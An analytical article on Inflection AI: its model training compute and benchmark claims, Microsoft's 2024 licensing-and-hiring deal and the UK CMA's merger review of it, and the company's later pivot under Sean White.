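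Inflection trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the planned cluster. The reported 10^25 FLOP of training compute is believable, because 5,000 chips running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would need 58 days, and the company had almost five months between the funding announcement and the release. Inflection also used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, which may have shortened the run. The company called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world. It based this mainly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which only GPT-4 did better, and on a comparison with the largest version of PaLM 2, which Inflection-2 beat on most of the standard tests. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder says his latest LLM Inflection-2 is the second best* noted that Inflection-2 fell well short of GPT-4 in coding and mathematics.

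Inflection claimed that Inflection-2.5 reached more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 percent of its training compute. Willison (2024), in *Inflection-2.5*, remarked that he had not known GPT-4's training compute was public. It wasn't, so the 40 percent must rest on an estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimate, Inflection-2.5 would have used slightly less compute than Inflection-2. More likely, Inflection assumed a somewhat higher total for GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 used the same 10^25 FLOP as Inflection-2, the total for GPT-4 would be 2.5 × 10^25, which is well within the uncertainty. In that case, Inflection-2.5 may have been Inflection-2 with a fairly small amount of further training, though Inflection described it only as an "upgraded" model.

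The 94 percent figure is harder to interpret than the 40 percent figure. It is an average of score ratios on tests that Inflection chose, and such ratios make models look closer than they are. If GPT-4 answers 85 percent of a test's questions correctly, a model at 94 percent of that level answers 80 percent correctly and so makes a third more mistakes. A model that guesses on a four-option test would be at 29 percent of GPT-4's level. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) put Inflection-1 at 72 percent of GPT-4's level, using the same kind of average.

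Inflection was careful in some of its testing. It found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples in MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, had wrong reference answers or flawed premises, and it published a corrected version. But on one coding test, it compared its March 2024 model with a GPT-4 result from May 2023.

By then, matching GPT-4 was no longer unusual. Willison counted Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large in GPT-4's class, where a month earlier GPT-4 had no rivals. Inflection caught up at about the same time as several others, which was impressive for its size but far from the lead the cluster was supposed to bring.

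In November 2023 Inflection wrote that it looked forward to using the full 22,000 GPUs, and told job applicants that it would "scale 100x from here". It expected to release a model about ten times larger in about six months, according to The Decoder. Ten times Inflection-2's training compute would have taken the full cluster about four and a half months, so the run had to start almost at once to meet that schedule. A hundredfold increase would have taken more than three and a half years. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff four months after the November announcement.

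Shortly afterwards, Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* argued that 22,000 H100s had not been enough to save a well-funded startup. Scaling laws are the observed patterns in how models improve as developers add compute and data. Inflection's fall is weak evidence against them, because the company never released a model that it said it had trained on 22,000 chips. The models it did release improved about as expected, from 72 to 94 percent of GPT-4's level with roughly ten times the training compute. Inflection's failure is better evidence that a company needs more than a model near the frontier to survive.

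### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI now compares AI data centers in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance, as its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. In late November 2026, it listed these as the five largest.

| Site | Owner | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Inflection's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 51 |
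| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 46 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 37 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 35 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 | 29 |

Not every new site is a single cluster like the one Inflection planned, because Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network joins them. The comparison therefore slightly overstates the gap, but the gap is still large between single clusters. The first cluster at Colossus 2, which started up in October 2025, had the computing power of 278,000 H100s, almost 13 times Inflection's plan.

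Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's cost at $35.8 billion, more than 23 times what Inflection raised in its two rounds. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, owns the chips but shares them with other companies, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Since August 2024, the size of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months.

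## What became of the money and the cluster after March 2024

In March 2024, the month it released Inflection-2.5, Inflection lost most of its roughly 70 employees to Microsoft. Microsoft announced on March 19 that it had hired Suleyman to run a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Inflection stayed independent and kept its models, its chatbot and Hoffman as a director.

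### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's staff and signed four agreements with the company, according to the CMA:

- a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to keep using it and to license it to others
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring
- an increase in Microsoft's existing line of credit, along with the end of the restrictions on its use
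- a transition agreement, under which some of the people Microsoft had just hired would give Inflection engineering help for a limited time

The CMA redacted every price, so the published figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes were the first to report a total of about $650 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most* split this into $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver. The pay packages for the new employees were extra, and a source told Fast Company Middle East that they probably brought the deal's cost to more than $1 billion.

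Microsoft paid $620 million, a high price for a copy of software that trailed GPT-4, which it could already use through OpenAI. It told the CMA that it wanted the license so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, valued the license more highly. In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), he credited it with making Microsoft one of the few companies able to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Both had an interest in their version, because a valuable license would have made the deal look more like a takeover, and White was trying to sell the same technology to other customers.

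Microsoft also told the CMA that it had not bought the whole company because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" and pointed to some further motives, which the CMA redacted.

Inflection's problem was a lack of income. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model. Microsoft argued to the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for developing new models. A person whose name the CMA redacted added that the move to Microsoft gave the team the financial resources to continue its work on consumer AI. At least without revenue, $1.5 billion was apparently not enough for what the founders wanted to do.

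### How the investors could get their money back

Microsoft's payment was only 43 percent of the $1.525 billion that Inflection had raised. But Inflection told its investors that they would get back more than they had invested, according to The Information. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, which drew on the same outlet's reporting, put the return at 1.5 times the investment for the first round and 1.1 times for the second. At those rates, Inflection owed its investors the following amounts.

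| | Invested | Reported return | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (2022) | $225 million | 1.5 times | $338 million |
| Second round (2023) | $1,300 million | 1.1 times | $1,430 million |
| Both rounds | $1,525 million | | $1,768 million |

Microsoft's $650 million left a gap of about $1.12 billion. Some of that could have come from money Inflection had not yet spent. Covering the whole gap this way would have required the company to have spent no more than about $410 million since its founding and to give investors everything that remained. This is conceivable, since renting all 22,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $280 million between the funding announcement and the deal, and Inflection may have been renting far fewer. VentureBeat wrote that Inflection had spent "a good chunk" of its funding on Pi, but gave no figure.

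Microsoft may have enlarged the line of credit because Inflection would have had nothing to operate on if it gave away all its cash. With the restrictions gone, Inflection could have paid its own money to shareholders and borrowed from Microsoft to keep operating. This is a guess, because neither company has disclosed how much Inflection borrowed or how it used the loan.

The cloud credit makes this calculation even harder. Unused credit counts as unspent money, but Inflection couldn't use it to pay investors who wanted cash. The investor that supplied the credit could have canceled whatever was left, which would have reduced what Inflection owed it. The split between cash and credit was never made public, so the amount of credit left in March 2024 isn't public either.

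Silicon UK reports that the "1.1 times" return included the value of the investors' existing shares in Inflection, so part of it was only on paper. If Microsoft's money had been the only cash available and first-round investors had been paid first, second-round investors would have received 24 cents in cash for each dollar. The other 86 cents would have been the assumed value of their shares in a company that had just lost almost all its staff.

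Some evidence suggests that first-round investors had priority. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported that Inflection was using the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested. Inflection had named both firms as first-round investors. If they received all of it in cash, they earned more than 20 percent a year, which is a respectable return given that the startup never found a business model. But the reports describe plans and promises, and the amounts investors finally received are not public.

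Nvidia was in a more comfortable position than most investors because it kept the revenue from the chips it had sold to CoreWeave, even if its Inflection shares had become worthless. Hoffman, whose firm Greylock was among the investors due to be paid, wrote on LinkedIn that it was a "good day for everyone involved in Inflection".

### What happened to the cluster

Bloomberg reported the week of the deal that Inflection was trying to shed some of its computing capacity and had asked CoreWeave for a partial refund. A refund implies that Inflection had paid at least some of the rent in advance. This is another reason to be careful when estimating its remaining cash, because prepaid rent was unavailable to shareholders unless CoreWeave returned it. CoreWeave did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and the outcome of the request is unknown.

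At least some computing capacity went to Microsoft. The CMA wrote that Microsoft "acquired compute clusters" in addition to the staff, know-how and license, but redacted the details, Microsoft's reason for wanting the clusters, and what Suleyman had told Inflection's employees about them. The simplest explanation is that Suleyman's team needed chips to continue its work and had already spent a year tuning these.

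In other sentences, the CMA uses the phrase "acquired access to the compute clusters" and the word "capacity", which would fit a rental contract better than a purchase of machines. CoreWeave very probably owned the hardware, so Microsoft most likely took over some or all of Inflection's contract. If it did, that would also have solved part of the problem that Inflection was taking to CoreWeave. It is not known how many chips were involved or whether Microsoft paid for them separately.

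There is no public evidence that all 22,000 H100s were ever installed. The most Inflection is known to have used is 5,000, to train Inflection-2, and the full cluster was still only planned in November 2023. The CMA's decision mentions an "initial cluster" that Inflection had commissioned, which suggests that the company ordered the chips in stages, but the rest of the sentence is redacted.

Inflection's attempt to shed capacity doesn't show how many GPUs it had either, because a company with hardly any model developers left would have had too many chips even with 5,000. CoreWeave may well have added thousands more between November and March. It is clear only that Inflection had the use of at least 5,000 H100s, and the announced figure of 22,000 remained unconfirmed.

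### Whether Microsoft had bought a business

UK merger law applies when one business comes under the control of another, so the deal's structure left it unclear whether the CMA could review it. According to its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on July 16 and cleared the deal on September 4.

Microsoft objected that it had acquired only "bare assets", meaning things like equipment or employees that any company could have obtained on the open market. Its case rested on these points:

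- Each employee had decided individually whether to resign from Inflection and accept Microsoft's offer. The offers did not depend on a minimum number of people accepting, and some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.
- Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property, and could license them to anyone.
- The people Microsoft hired were now working on Copilot, so Inflection's own business had not continued inside Microsoft.

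The CMA disagreed, holding that a team with its shared know-how can amount to a business by itself, particularly in a field where a model soon becomes obsolete unless the people who understand it keep developing it. In its view, Microsoft had obtained a group with existing projects, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring as many people individually. The CMA also noted that the waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made its offers, so this was not ordinary recruitment. The compute clusters counted as part of the deal, but the CMA wrote that it would have reached the same conclusion without them.

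The transition agreement supports the CMA's view. Inflection's new employees needed help from its former ones, who now worked for Microsoft, which makes it hard to argue that the business had stayed at Inflection. Microsoft had a better argument about the product. When Inflection confirmed in late August that Pi would continue, Microsoft wrote to the CMA that this showed Pi's future had remained with Inflection. But the legal test was whether at least part of Inflection's activities had moved, and the development of consumer AI clearly had.

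The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the regulator used the alternative test, a combined share of at least 25 percent of some category of goods or services. It found a combined share of 60 to 70 percent of UK web visits to a group of chatbots, nearly all of it from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI as part of Microsoft because it considered that Microsoft's investment gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI's policy. Copilot and Pi had at most 5 percent each, so the deal would have failed this test without ChatGPT's share.

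### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA decided that the deal was a merger but concluded that it did not matter much for competition. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, well behind the ninth. The ranking is flawed because it leaves out visits through mobile apps and Microsoft selected the 14 chatbots. But the trend supports the same conclusion, since Pi's share was roughly flat from January to April while many of its competitors grew.

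The CMA also asked those competitors about Inflection. Some were not familiar with it, and others described it as one of many AI companies. Inflection regarded Pi's emotional intelligence as its main advantage, but several competitors said other chatbots had similar abilities or that emotional intelligence was only one quality among many. Microsoft regularly tracked other companies in its internal documents but hardly mentioned Inflection. Inflection had barely begun to carry out its plans to sell models to businesses, and the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing distinctive in them.

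The CMA accepted that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competitors. But Inflection lacked users, and it is not clear that a larger cluster would have brought them. The finding depends on timing, because the CMA assessed Inflection as it stood before its next big increase in training compute, which was due by the middle of 2024. However, the CMA also considered Inflection's plans and judged that the company would probably have continued to struggle.

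Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the deal, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept cases from countries that lacked the power to review a merger themselves. The Commission then closed the matter, though it too considered the deal a merger in substance. Germany's competition authority reached the same view that November, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for it to intervene.

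The US Federal Trade Commission was among the regulators that said they were looking into whether companies had designed such deals to avoid scrutiny, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). No US finding on the Inflection deal appears to have been published. By August 2024, Amazon had also hired leaders of the startup Adept and licensed its technology, and Google had made a similar deal with Character.AI.

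### Inflection under Sean White

White, a former head of research and development at Mozilla, took over a company with a well-known chatbot, Pi, but few people to run it. On the day of the deal, Inflection said it would switch to building custom chatbots for businesses, and Fortune (2024) called Pi "soon-to-be-extinct". Axios reported that White considered phasing out the consumer version of Pi but decided to keep it.

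On August 26, 2024, Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi. The CMA's decision attributes the limit to strain on the company's GPUs. By then, fourteen months after announcing its cluster, Inflection had given up much of its computing capacity. White told Axios that the limit would mostly affect people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time. Inflection also let users export their conversations so they could take them to another chatbot.

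The new business depended less on scale. White told Tech Brew in March 2025 that many corporate customers wanted a model adapted to their company, and that some, especially in regulated industries, could not let their data leave their network. Inflection therefore offered models that ran on a customer's own machines. One such customer was a wealth management firm that White did not name. Hundreds of people were also paying to use the models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

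Inflection bought two small companies, BoostKPI for data analysis and Jelled.ai for work with email and other office systems. It also partnered with UiPath, which makes software for automating office tasks. White said Inflection was still producing larger models than before, but it would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs. He called the pursuit of AGI a distraction for the company.

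In one press release after the deal, Inflection AI described itself as "refounded" to serve enterprises, but this did not remain its main public message. In July 2026, the company announced a return to what it calls personal intelligence (Inflection AI, 2026). It introduced Pi Journeys, a version of the assistant for people going through changes like becoming a parent or switching careers, and gave Pi a better memory, reminders, to-do lists and help with shopping. White was still chief executive, and Hoffman, a co-founder, endorsed the new products.

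The announcement contains no figures for users, revenue or chips. It describes Pi as running on several "custom fine-tuned models", meaning models given further training for a particular purpose. It does not specify whether Inflection had trained the underlying models itself. If Inflection had not, it would need far less computing power than its founders had planned for.

There is no sign of a new funding round. GetLatka, a database of private companies, lists nothing after June 2023 and puts the staff at about 63 in 2026, close to the number before Microsoft's offers. It is a weak source, and labels the two rounds Series D and Series E even though Inflection considered the first a seed round. Inflection has presumably relied on customers' payments, whatever remained of its original funding, and possibly Microsoft's loan.
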